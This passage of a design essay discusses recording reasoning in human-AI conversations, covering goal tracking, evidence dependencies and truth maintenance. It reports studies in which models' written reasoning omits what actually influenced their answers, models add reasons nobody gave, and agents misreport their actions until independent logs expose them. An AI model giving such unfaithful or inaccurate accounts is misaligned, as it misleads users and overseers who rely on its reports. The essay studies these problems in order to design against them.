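If she fills in the record afterwards, she may get the "proposed by" column wrong. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas, and which elaborations of them, had come from an AI. The odds of correctly remembering the source of an elaboration were 65% lower when the AI had supplied only the idea, and 63% lower when it had supplied only the elaboration, than when people had done both themselves. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered. Software can avoid this error by recording the source of each proposal when it appears.

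A second option is for a language model to extract the entries from the conversation, which takes the analyst almost no effort. *Orality* (Li, Tian and Liu, 2026) presents a system that does this with speech, turning what a person says into a diagram of linked ideas that they can rearrange and correct. It also offers a history of how their thoughts evolved. Participants in an earlier eight-person study had struggled to organise their own transcripts with a chatbot, partly because it was hard to merge new remarks with old ones without duplicating them. An extraction model would have the same difficulty at turn 3, where it has to classify replacing supplier B as a new goal or a new version of the first one.

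The best accuracy figures come from *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026), which describes a writing tool that uses a language model to find the claims in an essay and the reasons offered for each, then checks whether each reason supports its claim. On a sample of 100 human-annotated essays, the links between reasons and claims overlapped with the annotations by 91.2%, and the models tested identified the main claim about 90% of the time.

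Hugenroth and colleagues found that the check on whether reasons support claims was 87% accurate, but they tested it on 100 sentence pairs from a standard dataset, not on arguments in essays. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%. They also instruct the model to assume that the evidence is true, so in the factory case the same check could flag a weak step from the log to the decision but would never detect that the log was mislabelled.

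Even if each of the seven entries in the table had a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the whole table would be right only 48% of the time. Extracting a record from a conversation is probably harder than extracting one from a finished essay, because a conversation has at least two authors, and a message like "go ahead" makes sense only beside the one before it. OnGoal's automatic evaluation of goals also makes errors.

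A model may also add reasons that nobody gave. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025), five models produced arguments for decisions that experts had already explained. The models recovered about 63% of the experts' arguments, but only about 28% of what they wrote matched an expert's argument. Around 65% of it was helpful material that the experts hadn't considered. Such additions would be welcome in a design meeting, but a record of what the analyst thought at turn 6 is wrong if it includes a good argument she never made, and it makes her look more careful than she was. Current models may match experts more closely than these older ones, but the designer would still have to instruct them to leave a reason blank when nobody gave one.

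The third option is for the model to draft an entry and the person to confirm it. At turn 3, the interface could show the assistant's suggestion and the analyst's "go ahead", along with the question "Is this now the goal, instead of finding the cause?" She can correct the entry quickly, and her answer establishes whether the goal has changed, which neither the transcript nor the model could establish alone.

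A person can't confirm every entry. In Penkov and Shen's notebook, the typical gap between entries was one to two seconds for AI agents and 9 to 23 seconds for people. Someone asked to approve entries at the agents' pace would probably stop reading them, which would make the confirmations meaningless. The interface could instead request confirmation only for entries that change a goal, withdraw evidence or alter a judgment, and mark the rest as unconfirmed. The analysts interviewed for *IntentLint* (2026) wanted shared notebooks to include both the stated and the inferred intentions of people and AI assistants, but they doubted that AI agents could reliably record changes to the data. An interface that labels inferred entries as inferred can include both kinds of intention without requiring analysts to trust the agents' records.

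### Correcting one element

Once the reasoning is in separate entries, the analyst can respond to one of them. Suppose she learns about the mislabelled log and clicks thumbs down on the assistant's summary. The assistant can't tell whether she dislikes the arithmetic, the tone, the data or the whole idea of comparing suppliers. It might make the summary more polite but still use the bad log.

Dasgupta and colleagues propose element-referenced feedback, in which the user marks the part of the reasoning that is at fault, such as a false assumption, a gap in the evidence, an omitted consequence or a point of view the user does not share. The analyst could write, "This assumption is wrong because the supplier labels in the log are not reliable." This gives the assistant something specific to fix and leaves her first question and the list of losses unchanged. It also records her standard of evidence,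 so that she or a colleague can apply it to the next log.

Nobody had stated that assumption, so it does not appear in the table. A model could have added it at turn 4 as an inferred entry, and she could then have questioned it before the summary and the judgment depended on it. A designer would have to choose which assumptions to list, since every log depends on dozens.

Current models may not be able to use this feedback as intended. Dasgupta and colleagues want a model told "this assumption is wrong" to revise only the relevant part of its reasoning, but they describe this as a goal for future research. A record helps a little, because the software can look up which entries rest on the faulty one and ask the model to redo only those. The analyst also has to know where the fault lies. Sometimes she will only sense that something is off, and she may guess if the interface makes her choose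 a category. A general "something is wrong here" button would be useful in those cases.

### The AI's stated reasons

The "reason given" column is the hardest to trust. Suppose the assistant had written at turn 3 that it suggested supplier B because supplier faults are a common cause of sudden rises in defects. That may be true of factories, but it may not be what led the model to suggest supplier B.

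Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. They often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one option, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

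Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An interface that shows or records only the final answers may therefore leave out influences that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

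These rates come from multiple-choice questions with planted hints, which are very different from a conversation about suppliers, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how often an assistant's reasons will be wrong at work. They do show that a plausible reason can leave out what actually influenced the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, reaches the same general conclusion and notes that a model can correct a mistake without saying so, leaving the mistake in its written reasoning.

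It can also be hard to tell which written steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning changed its chance of reaching its final answer, by stopping the model at each step and letting it finish 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. Its chance of reaching that answer did not change after the first statement but rose from about 52% to 94% after the second, although the two sentences look almost equally important on the page. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but well short of what was possible. The work covers small models solving maths problems, but it is a reason not to design a display that ranks an assistant's reasons by how important they sound.

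*Position* (2026) describes a way to test a model's stated reason. Researchers alter the factor that the model gave as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if an assistant recommends dropping supplier B because of its failure rate, the software could swap the failure rates of suppliers A and B and rerun the question. If the assistant still recommends dropping supplier B, the failure rate was probably not the reason for the recommendation. Each test requires an extra run of the model, so it makes more sense for a few decisive reasons than for every entry.

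### People's stated reasons

The column is also unreliable when a person fills it in. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments, and instead explain them with general theories about why people do things. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains that, by their standard, even an accurate report does not prove that the person observed the cause, because the person may have inferred it from their own behaviour.

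*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to detect 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

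Newer work suggests that many people do notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with colour photographs and no card tricks, and gave people five seconds to look before explaining their choice. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at once. After the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected rounds, the share reported at either point rose to 92.1%. With black-and-white faces, the figures were 59.8% and 71.7%. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps they did not mention than after ordinary rounds, which suggests that they detected at least some of those swaps.

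Ten of the 41 people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap while it was happening. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the false results were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choices they never made. The "accepted by" column may therefore be as unreliable as the recorded reasons. The analyst might notice at turn 3 that the assistant has changed her question, assume that this is how the tool works, and go along with it. If someone later asked why she had wanted to replace supplier B, she might give a reason even if she had never made that choice.

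People do have some insight into how they choose, though. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weight people said they gave each feature of an option with the weights that best fitted their actual choices. The average correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies, and between a third and a half of participants correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as chance would predict. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that such correlations typically ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 in earlier research. If the analyst says that cost mattered most to her, it probably did, but the record should not present her statement as a measurement.

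### What a record can still establish

None of this makes the record false. The entry for turn 3 records that the assistant proposed a new goal and that the analyst replied "go ahead". Both facts can be checked against the transcript, and they are true whatever went on inside the model or the analyst. The entry would go wrong only if it included a further claim, such as that the assistant's suggestion caused her to stop caring about the original question. Establishing that would require a comparison with people who did not receive the suggestion, as in the experiments with opinionated writing assistants.

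Vispute and Kadam defend self-reported reasoning on similar grounds. Doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reports, and both professions use them to review decisions. A reason written down at the time also preserves a distinction that is hard to recover later. In their example, two agents run the same check on a database, one because it is working through a list and the other because it recognised a code in the error message. The actions alone don't show why each agent ran the check, but a reason recorded at the time is a claim that can be tested.

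Vispute and Kadam test some of those claims by having separate software log what an agent does. If an agent reports that it searched one region's systems when it actually searched another's, the independent log exposes the mismatch. An interface for the analyst could likewise record which files the assistant opened for the summary at turn 5, instead of asking the assistant which ones it used. Vispute and Kadam have published only a plan for evaluating their full design, so it is not yet clear how well this works across many tasks.

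The wording on the screen should claim only what the record can support. The interface can safely display "The assistant suggested this goal, and you agreed at turn 3", but not "The assistant changed your mind". It can also label the column "reason given" and leave the cell empty when there was none, as the table does for the change of goal.

### Privacy

A reasoning record is more revealing than the chat it comes from, because anyone with access can search it. Someone would have to read the whole chat to learn that the analyst tends to accept suggestions without giving a reason, but they could use the record to count how often she does it. The table that helps her notice her habits could also help an employer rank her against her colleagues, and if she suspects this, she may start writing her reasons for the employer to read.

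A record of how someone used AI can easily become an assessment of that person. In Bousmah's prototype, an AI model reads a conversation, scores the person out of 100 on how well they directed the work, and rates the conversation's privacy risk. Bousmah tried it on reports from 19 engineering students and says the aim is to document how they used AI, not to catch misconduct, but a university that adopted the scores could use them for other purposes.

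The prototype does not store conversations by default, which limits the damage from a leak. But unless the student has kept the conversation, nobody can later check a score against the words behind it. The analyst's record has the same problem, since its most trustworthy entries link to the transcript. A designer could keep only the short quotations that support each entry, but this might lose the context that gave a phrase like "go ahead" its meaning.

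Vispute and Kadam's system stores its records on the user's own machine by default. It deletes them after 14 days or once there are more than 50, except for any that someone has marked to keep, and it lets people remove individual fields before sharing a record more widely. Those limits were designed for software agents, but a person reasoning through a half-formed idea has a stronger claim to them. When the manager joins at turn 9, the analyst might choose to share the current goal, evidence and judgments without the history of who agreed to what. Her manager then couldn't see that the original question about the defects is still open.

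## Showing how goals have changed

In the factory record, the new goal at turn 3 is labeled "Goal 1, v2", which implies that deciding whether to replace supplier B is a later version of the analyst's first goal, finding out why defects rose. But she may have meant to pursue both goals, or she may have dropped the first without noticing. A designer needs a way to distinguish these cases before an interface can show the analyst the change clearly.

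Goals change in five main ways:

| Change | What the analyst might say | What happens to her first goal |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | "I need the cause, with evidence that would convince the plant manager" | It stays open in a more exact form |
| Adding | "I also need to know how many bad parts reached customers" | It stays open beside the new goal |
| Dropping | "We're discontinuing this product, so the cause no longer matters" | She gives it up, and nothing takes its place |
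| Reordering | "Count the parts that reached customers first, then find the cause" | It stays open but has to wait |
| Replacing | "Let's decide whether to replace supplier B" | She stops working on it, although it has no answer |

Refining and replacing a goal are the easiest changes to confuse. One test is whether she could fully achieve the new goal without achieving the old one. If she can prove the cause to the plant manager, she has found the cause, so the first row is a refinement. But she could decide about supplier B without learning why defects rose, so that goal is a replacement. For example, she might drop B because its parts fail more often than any other supplier's, even if they failed just as often before the rise and the real cause is a machine that has drifted out of adjustment.

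At turn 3, the replacement looks like a refinement because it concerns the same defects and is more concrete than an open question about causes. It also resembles a useful step, checking whether B's parts account for the increase, which would have told the analyst something about the cause. The assistant skipped that check and suggested the decision that might follow from it. The analyst accepted the suggestion with "go ahead" and didn't mention her first question.

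Nobody can be sure at turn 3 that she has replaced her first goal. If she returns to the cause at turn 6, she has only added a goal. The change becomes a replacement as more turns pass without any work on the first goal. An interface that has to label the change immediately could therefore use "new goal, first goal still open" and revise the label later.

The answer also depends on how broadly she describes her goal. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and sorts them by the kind of intent each one handles. It distinguishes a distal intent, which specifies an end state and leaves the means open, from a proximal intent, which specifies a concrete operation. Suppose the analyst's distal intent is to bring the defect rate back down. Finding the cause and replacing a supplier are both means to that end, and she may have good reason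 to switch from one to the other. But replacing B will reverse the rise in defects only if B caused it, and she has stopped investigating whether it did. If the record includes the purpose of each goal, the interface can show her that the decision still depends on her first question.

### How OnGoal tracks goals

OnGoal, the chat interface by Coscia and colleagues, tracks goals in three stages, using a language model separate from the one the person is talking to.

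First, it infers goals from the user's latest message. It copies out every clause that is a question, request, offer or suggestion, and summarises in one sentence how to address it. Next, it merges these goals with the existing list. It combines a new goal with an old one if they are similar, replaces an old goal if a new one contradicts it, and keeps any goal that is unique. Finally, it judges whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal on the merged list. It explains each judgment in one sentence and quotes phrases from the reply as evidence.

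Coscia and colleagues published the instructions they gave the model, so readers can predict where the factory conversation would cause trouble. The first stage reads the analyst's messages, but at turn 3 she typed only "go ahead" to accept a goal in the assistant's message. The model might extract "go ahead" as a request that does not mention supplier B, or extract nothing.

Suppose she had typed "Work out whether we should drop supplier B" instead. This does not contradict her first goal, so the rule for replacing a goal should not apply. If the model treats the two goals as similar, it will combine them into something like "find out why defects rose and whether to drop supplier B". A reply about supplier B alone might then count as confirming the combined goal, and her first question would no longer be tracked separately. If the model treats the new goal as unique, it will keep both. It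 should then mark each later reply about supplier B alone as ignoring the question about the cause, which would clearly show that she had moved away from it.

None of the three merging operations covers dropping or reordering a goal. Users can mark a goal as complete, which removes it from evaluation, but if the analyst gave up on a question, she would not want to mark it as complete.

The results appear both beside the conversation and within it. Small marks under each user message show the goals inferred from it. Marks under each reply are green for goals it confirms, red for goals it contradicts and yellow for goals it ignores. Clicking a mark opens the explanation and either the phrase the goal came from or the evidence in the reply.

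A side panel lists the current goals. Users can add a goal there, lock one so that the model cannot merge it, or restore one that the model has merged. A second tab shows a top-to-bottom timeline with three rows for each exchange. The first row shows the newly inferred goals, the second shows the merged list with lines from the goals that fed into it, and the third shows the evaluations. A third tab lists the same events in words.

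When users select one goal, the chat shows only the replies that the model evaluated against that goal and highlights the evidence. Users can also highlight key phrases, or the sentences that are most and least similar across replies, to see whether the assistant is repeating itself.

The analyst could use the coloured marks to see whether the latest reply dealt with her first question, and the single-goal history would help her find the last reply that did. Both views show how well the assistant is following her goals. She would need the timeline or the list of events to see how the goals themselves had changed.

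### What the OnGoal study tested

Coscia and colleagues tested OnGoal with 20 people, most of them students in computing fields. Ten used OnGoal and ten used a plain version of the chat. They had 15 minutes to produce a five-paragraph article of tips, and a GPT model wrote all the text. The article was for two imaginary bosses who each set three goals. One wanted conversational language, storytelling and rich imagery, while the other wanted formal language, research evidence and facts instead of figurative language.

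Both groups could see the six goals on screen, but only the OnGoal group saw the evaluations and the displays based on them. After each reply, participants rated whether it met one randomly chosen goal and whether the replies so far had met that goal consistently. After the task, they reviewed their ratings and could change them.

According to the paper's abstract, people spent less time and effort with OnGoal. Participants' ratings support the claim about effort. The OnGoal group rated mental demand at 2.7 on average, compared with 3.9 for the other group, and reported that reviewing their goals took less effort.

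The results on time are more mixed. On average, the OnGoal group spent less time reading than the group without it (56.8 seconds vs. 66.5), but more time evaluating goals (34.1 vs. 29.8) and reviewing them (24.4 vs. 19.7). Coscia and colleagues describe the evidence for all three differences as weak. The averages add up to about 115 seconds with OnGoal and 116 without it, so people seem to have spent their time differently without saving any.

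The largest difference came after the task, when participants took 30.0 seconds to check their reviews with OnGoal and 16.8 without it. Coscia and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (21.2 to 38.9 and 12.0 to 21.7), so the result does not meet their own standard for significance. An overlap this small is still compatible with a real difference. Coscia and colleagues suggest that OnGoal encouraged people to review more when they were not under time pressure. Checking may also have taken longer because there was more on the screen.

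OnGoal did not clearly lead to better replies. Its evaluator confirmed an average of 3.7 goals in the OnGoal group and 3.8 in the other group. These averages are only a rough guide to quality because Coscia and colleagues had not checked the evaluator against expert annotations.

The six goals in the study could not change, which is its main limitation for anyone who wants to show changing goals. Coscia and colleagues loaded them in advance, locked them against merging, and disabled the buttons for adding, completing and restoring goals. The model could still infer and merge other goals from participants' messages, but the task did not depend on them. Conversations also averaged only three to five turns, which left little history to display. The study tested whether people could see how well an assistant was following fixed instructions, but hardly tested whether they would notice a change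 in their own goals.

This may explain why participants rated the timeline and the list of events as the least useful features, at 3 and 2 out of 7. Those who used them said they were less helpful when they had a few fixed goals, and preferred them for reviewing the history of their own goals. The analyst might find the timeline more useful, since her goals did change. Even the explanations, which participants considered the most useful feature for evaluating a reply, scored only 4.2.

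### When the evaluator influences the person

Participants rated the accuracy of goal inference 4.1 out of 5 and merging 4.0, but goal evaluation only 2.9. Some said the evaluator cited similar evidence as satisfying a goal in one case and as ignoring it in another.

Even so, they tended to agree with the evaluations they could see. The software evaluated replies for both groups, and participants' own ratings matched its evaluations more often in the group that saw them. Coscia and colleagues think this is probably because the evaluations were on the screen. In the group that did not see the evaluations, average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 whether or not a person's rating matched. In the OnGoal group, it was 4.7 when the rating matched and 3.5 when it did not, although the evidence for the drop was weak.

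Some participants changed their rating from "no" to "yes" after reading the evaluator's explanation, and one said the quoted examples had changed their mind. This could be learning, because anyone can check whether an article contains a metaphor, and a person who finds one they had missed has a better reason for their answer. If the evaluator was right, the change was useful, and it was not excessive because the person examined the evidence.

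However, the evaluator's instructions call for phrases that support its explanation and don't require any that count against it. A person who reads only the quoted metaphors could conclude that the article has rich imagery, although most of the article is plain. The OnGoal group also rated the assistant higher on average for how well it had addressed their goals (4.5 compared with 4.1), even though the evaluator had not confirmed more goals in their conversations than in the other group's. They may have spotted successes that the other group missed, or the explanations may have made them easier to satisfy. Independent grading of the replies could have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

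The evaluator can also change what a goal means. Coscia and colleagues report that explanations often led people to reconsider or revise their goals based on the model's interpretation. One participant felt that the system had introduced a right and a wrong answer where there had been none, and said, "I was fighting the LLM for what I wanted." A goal such as "engage storytelling" can mean several things. If a person accepts the evaluator's standard for meeting it, the timeline would not show that the goal has changed, because its wording is the same.

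This could do more harm in the factory. Suppose the assistant replies that supplier B has the highest failure rate, and the evaluator marks "find out why defects rose" as confirmed. The analyst would see a green mark next to a question that is still unanswered. She might then stop looking for the cause, partly because of an interface meant to show her how her goal had changed.

A designer can reduce this influence by asking the person for a verdict before showing the evaluator's, or by having the evaluator quote evidence on both sides. Coscia and colleagues suggest letting users rate or edit evaluations, which would have helped participants who disagreed with the system and had no way to correct it. But if the evaluator adapts too closely to a user, it may approve whatever the user already believes.

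The interface could also leave out the evaluations, since OnGoal's stages can run separately. The analyst would then lose the yellow marks that might have alerted her to the neglected question. A plainer notice, such as "No reply has discussed this goal since turn 3", would serve much of the same purpose. The software would still have to judge which replies are relevant, but not whether the question has been answered.

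### Tools that let people edit their goals

Other tools turn a request into parts that the user can change directly. *IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that splits a prompt into a general goal, such as writing a scientific article, and more specific intents, such as keeping it short. Users can edit or delete each intent, or adjust it with controls such as sliders. Hovering over an intent highlights the matching parts of the text.

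Twelve people used IntentFlow and an ordinary chat interface for 20 minutes each, then reviewed their sessions and labelled most of their own actions. Per session, they restated misunderstood intents an average of 4.33 times in the chat and 0.50 times in IntentFlow. They adjusted and deleted existing intents more often in IntentFlow (4.50 adjustments compared with 1.17, and 1.00 deletions compared with 0.17).

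An interface that infers changes in goals from a chat would report many that had not happened if it recorded each restatement as a change. Restatements made up about 43% of the additions, deletions, corrections and adjustments in the ordinary chat, but a person who repeats a request for a shorter text has not changed their goal. The interface may also miss abandoned goals if it waits for people to mention them, because people rarely asked the chat assistant to drop something.

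IntentFlow would probably not have helped the analyst at turn 3, when the analyst replaced the general goal. Kim and colleagues draw on communication research to treat the general goal as stable and the specific intents as changeable. Users can edit the general goal, but the task in the study fixed it, for example as a social media post explaining a scientific concept.

*Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a slide-making tool in which users guide the AI with short tags. They can write a tag, choose a suggested one or take one from existing material, then explore alternatives in a drop-down list or fine-tune it with a slider. They can also use tags to change a single slide. OnGoal applies every goal to the whole reply, so it cannot represent a request that concerns only one part. Recording the scope of each goal would let an interface distinguish a change to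 one slide from a change to the purpose of the whole presentation.

Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Prompt Middleware*, developed controls for people who want an AI to explain something, such as a spreadsheet formula or a piece of code. The software generates options to suit each request, such as what the person wants to learn or how the answer should be laid out. According to Microsoft's *Promptions*, which describes a tool based on this approach, 38 professionals strongly preferred such controls to fixed ones. Drosos and colleagues describe a survey of 38 people as formative, meaning it explored users' needs to inform the design, so it is unclear how much of the reported preference comes from experience with the finished tool.

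These tools make a person's current intentions easier to see and change, but they do less to show how those intentions developed. IntentFlow comes closest, because it saves each version of the text with the intents behind it and lets users return to earlier versions. But as with a chat log, users would have to suspect that their intentions had changed before they thought to look back.

The controls can also influence the goal they are meant to express. Ram and colleagues point out that people who choose from AI-generated options would have arrived at a different intent if the AI had offered different options. If a tool offered the analyst controls for price, delivery time and contract length after turn 3, she could adjust each one to suit her without ever being reminded of the cause of the defects.

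### Choices for the designer

A designer has to decide whether the interface will infer goals or rely on people to state them. Some OnGoal participants put all their goals in the first message and some introduced a few at a time, while others never stated them and asked for changes as they read the replies. An interface that relied on stated goals would work poorly for the last group. It would also have missed the analyst's second goal, which she accepted but never stated.

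The software could infer that goal if it read the assistant's messages as well as hers. Inferring a goal from a single prompt already seems fairly reliable. Kim and colleagues asked 60 people to assess IntentFlow's output for 12 prompts, and the participants agreed 95% of the time that the goal it had extracted matched the user's objective. But those cases had no earlier goal for comparison, so the result does not show how well software can recognise a change. The safer design is to start from the goal the person stated and ask them to confirm inferred changes, as with other entries in the reasoning record.

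The record could also show how firmly the person holds a goal. Ram and colleagues reviewed systems that were mostly for creative work, such as writing, coding and design, and found that almost none distinguished a tentative preference from a firm commitment. The analyst's "go ahead" may have meant only that the idea was worth exploring. Ram and colleagues suggest letting users mark an intention as provisional, though they have not tested this. If the analyst marked the supplier decision as provisional, finding the cause would remain her main goal until she said otherwise.

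The designer must also choose which changes to show. Participants in the IntentFlow study added, adjusted or deleted an intent about nine times in 20 minutes. Most of those changes were probably harmless, and a notice for each one would make an important change easy to miss.

An interface that shows only replacements has to recognise them, and even a fairly accurate classifier would produce many false alarms. Suppose a session contains ten changes, one of which is a replacement. If the software detects 90% of replacements and mistakes 10% of other changes for replacements, it will average 0.9 correct notices and 0.9 false ones per session. Half its notices will be wrong, and people might learn to dismiss them.

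A simpler option is to keep the first goal on screen beside the current one, with the full history available on request. The software would not need to classify each change, because the person could compare the goals themselves. This also helps when a goal changes in small steps, because the latest goal may look close to the one before it but very different from the first.

Finally, the designer has to decide who may merge or delete a goal. OnGoal merges goals automatically and relies on users to lock or restore them, which is risky. In the study task, the writer had to satisfy one boss who wanted conversational language and another who wanted formal language. If those goals had been unlocked and had arrived one after the other, OnGoal would have followed its rule for contradictions and instructed the model to replace the first with the second. Goals can conflict because the job requires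 a compromise, and an interface that removes one of them hides the problem the person has to solve.

An interface could let the software propose merging two goals but leave the decision to the person, and keep the original wording of both in the record. The same rule should apply to closing a goal, especially when an assistant has just proposed a replacement. People will not always tidy the list, so goals not discussed for several turns could move to a separate section that shows when work on them stopped. The analyst's question about the cause would stay there, marked "open since turn 1, last discussed before turn 3", until she answered it or decided to drop it.

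## Showing how the evidence has changed

When the analyst withdraws the inspection log at turn 8, the assistant's summary and the list of losses no longer have support. She may not realise this, and at turn 9 she accepts her manager's addition to the list, although she has withdrawn the only evidence against supplier B.

Some changes to an evidence base are much easier to see than others. A list of attached files is enough to show that people have added or withdrawn sources. People also correct sources, as the warehouse would if it fixed the labels and reissued the log. They give a source more or less weight when they learn about its quality, for example that inspectors had looked harder at B's parts than at anyone else's. They may also discover that one source depends on another, so that two apparent reasons for a conclusion are really one. The conclusion then has less support, but the list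 of files stays the same.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A short calculation shows how much difference a hidden dependency can make. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{B is at fault})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{B is not at fault})}$$

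Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1 that supplier B is at fault, a probability of 0.50. She thinks a log like hers is four times as likely if B is at fault as if B is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

The assistant then writes in its summary that B has the highest failure rate. Her probability should stay at 0.80, because the assistant had only the log to work from. Given that log, it would have written the same summary whether or not B was at fault, so the summary's likelihood ratio is 1 once she has counted the log. If she instead treated the summary as an independent source with the same likelihood ratio as the log, she would wrongly raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

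| Event | Probability if the record links the summary to the log | Probability if the record treats the summary as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Turn 4: log added | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Turn 5: summary added | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Turn 8: log withdrawn | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the right-hand column, all the support remaining at turn 8 comes from a summary of a log the analyst no longer trusts. The error is hard to spot because the probability does drop, from 0.94 to 0.80, so she might think the software had taken full account of the withdrawal. How sure she needs to be before dropping a supplier depends on how much harm each mistake would do, but she should start from the correct probability.

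A probability of 0.50 doesn't clear supplier B. It means that she no longer has evidence either way. A corrected log could count in B's favour: if the new version were half as likely with B at fault as without, the probability would fall to 0.33. If she kept the original log but learned that inspectors had checked B's parts more closely, she might lower its likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, which would give 0.67. An interface should use different words for these changes because they lead to different conclusions. (The warehouse's discovery that some of the bad parts came from elsewhere is also slight evidence in B's favour, which the table leaves out.)

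Dependence can also be partial. Suppose the assistant had combined the log with delivery figures to calculate a failure rate for each supplier. The summary would then add information that wasn't in the log, and its likelihood ratio might be 1.5 instead of 1. The odds would be 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. Removing the log would still mean removing the summary, since nobody can calculate the rates from the delivery figures alone.

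Few analysts could defend a likelihood ratio of 4 over one of 3, so a display of "0.80" would look more exact than it is. An interface can avoid most of the double counting without using probabilities if it groups sources by origin. A label such as "Two items, both from the inspection log" would show the analyst that the summary is not independent evidence.

### Truth maintenance

In the 1970s, researchers worked out how software could track dependencies like these. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) summarises a method for programs that reason from a store of beliefs, which are statements the program currently treats as true. A truth maintenance system attaches a justification to each belief, often a list of other beliefs that support it. When one belief changes, the system rechecks whether each belief that depends on it still has support.

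Withdrawing the log at turn 8 would start this process. The log is the summary's only justification, so the summary loses its support. The judgment that keeping B means paying for scrap and rework relies on both the log and the summary, so it loses its support too. The longer list of losses at turn 9 relies on the same two sources, so the system can mark it as unsupported as soon as it appears. The analyst's first goal depends on neither source and does not change.

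A belief can also rest on the absence of another belief. The analyst accepted the log's labels because she had no reason to doubt them, and the system can store that as an assumption that holds unless there is evidence against it. The warehouse's report is such evidence, so adding it to the record removes the assumption and everything that relied on the labels. Doyle calls this kind of record a non-monotonic dependency system, meaning that new information can reduce the number of conclusions that stand.

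The stored justifications also help locate a mistake. Some chat interfaces let people edit an old message and continue from there. To remove the log this way, the analyst would have to return to turn 4 and lose everything after it, including work unrelated to the log. Doyle's alternative, dependency-directed backtracking, follows the justifications from a contradiction back to the assumptions that produced it and leaves unrelated work unchanged.

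In a system like Doyle's, each belief is either in or out, and the beliefs that are in must be consistent. This is awkward when people disagree about which source is wrong. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a version that labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. De Kleer saw the need for this in his work on electronic circuits. A program that looks for a fault assumes that each component works, then finds which of those assumptions cannot all be true, so it has to handle contradictory assumptions at the same time.

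At turn 8, the analyst's assumption that the log's labels are right conflicts with her assumption that the warehouse's records are right. A system like de Kleer's would record that they can't both be true, without forcing her to choose between them. It would mark each claim with the assumptions it depends on and remove only conclusions that depend on both. If her manager still trusted the log, the interface could show what follows from each assumption side by side.

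The labels also show whether a conclusion has other support. Suppose customers had complained about parts stamped with B's name before anyone looked at the log. The claim that B is at fault would then hold under either assumption, that the log is sound or that the complaints are. Withdrawing the log would remove only the first assumption, so the claim would still hold under the second.

Philosophers disagree about whether an analyst should abandon a belief as soon as its recorded reason fails. On one view she should, while on another she can keep the belief as long as it fits with everything else she believes, however she came to hold it. An engineer who has watched B's parts fail for years could reasonably remain suspicious after losing the log. The interface should therefore flag the unsupported judgment and let her decide whether to keep it. If she does, it should prompt her to add her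 own experience as the new reason.

### Dependencies when a language model writes the record

Truth maintenance was designed for programs that could store the reason for each inference as they made it. A language model doesn't automatically record what its summaries depend on. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) addresses this problem in networks of facts that AI agents build from documents. Running the model again cannot recover the missing reasons, so the method has the model write a "receipt" citing the evidence it used whenever it creates an item. When someone later withdraws a source, ordinary software looks up the receipts without calling the model, which took between 1 and 21 milliseconds on a network of 24,381 items.

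A receipt is the model's own account of which evidence it used, so it may be wrong. *Keep Your Receipts* tests this by deleting the cited evidence and checking whether the model still produces the same item from what remains. If it does, the item didn't depend on that evidence as stated in the receipt. Most of the failures came from asking for receipts in the wrong form. When the same model had to write one receipt per sentence, its receipts were 100% faithful in one case and 88% faithful in another. Receipts for single sentences also let the software keep the parts of a summary that are still supported. If the assistant's summary had one sentence on failure rates and another on delivery dates, the analyst would lose only the sentence on failure rates.

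Software also needs to detect when something has undermined a source. The analyst marked the log as withdrawn, so the software doesn't have to infer this. If she had only mentioned that the warehouse changed its labels in January, a model would have to infer that the log might be affected. *TRACE* (2026), a design for AI agents that share a memory, splits this inference into two steps. A model first proposes pairs of statements in which the later one might undermine the earlier one, then checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel itinerary, but a later conversation about train travel doesn't. Rejecting the old statement doesn't establish the new one, so the warehouse's account would still need its own check.

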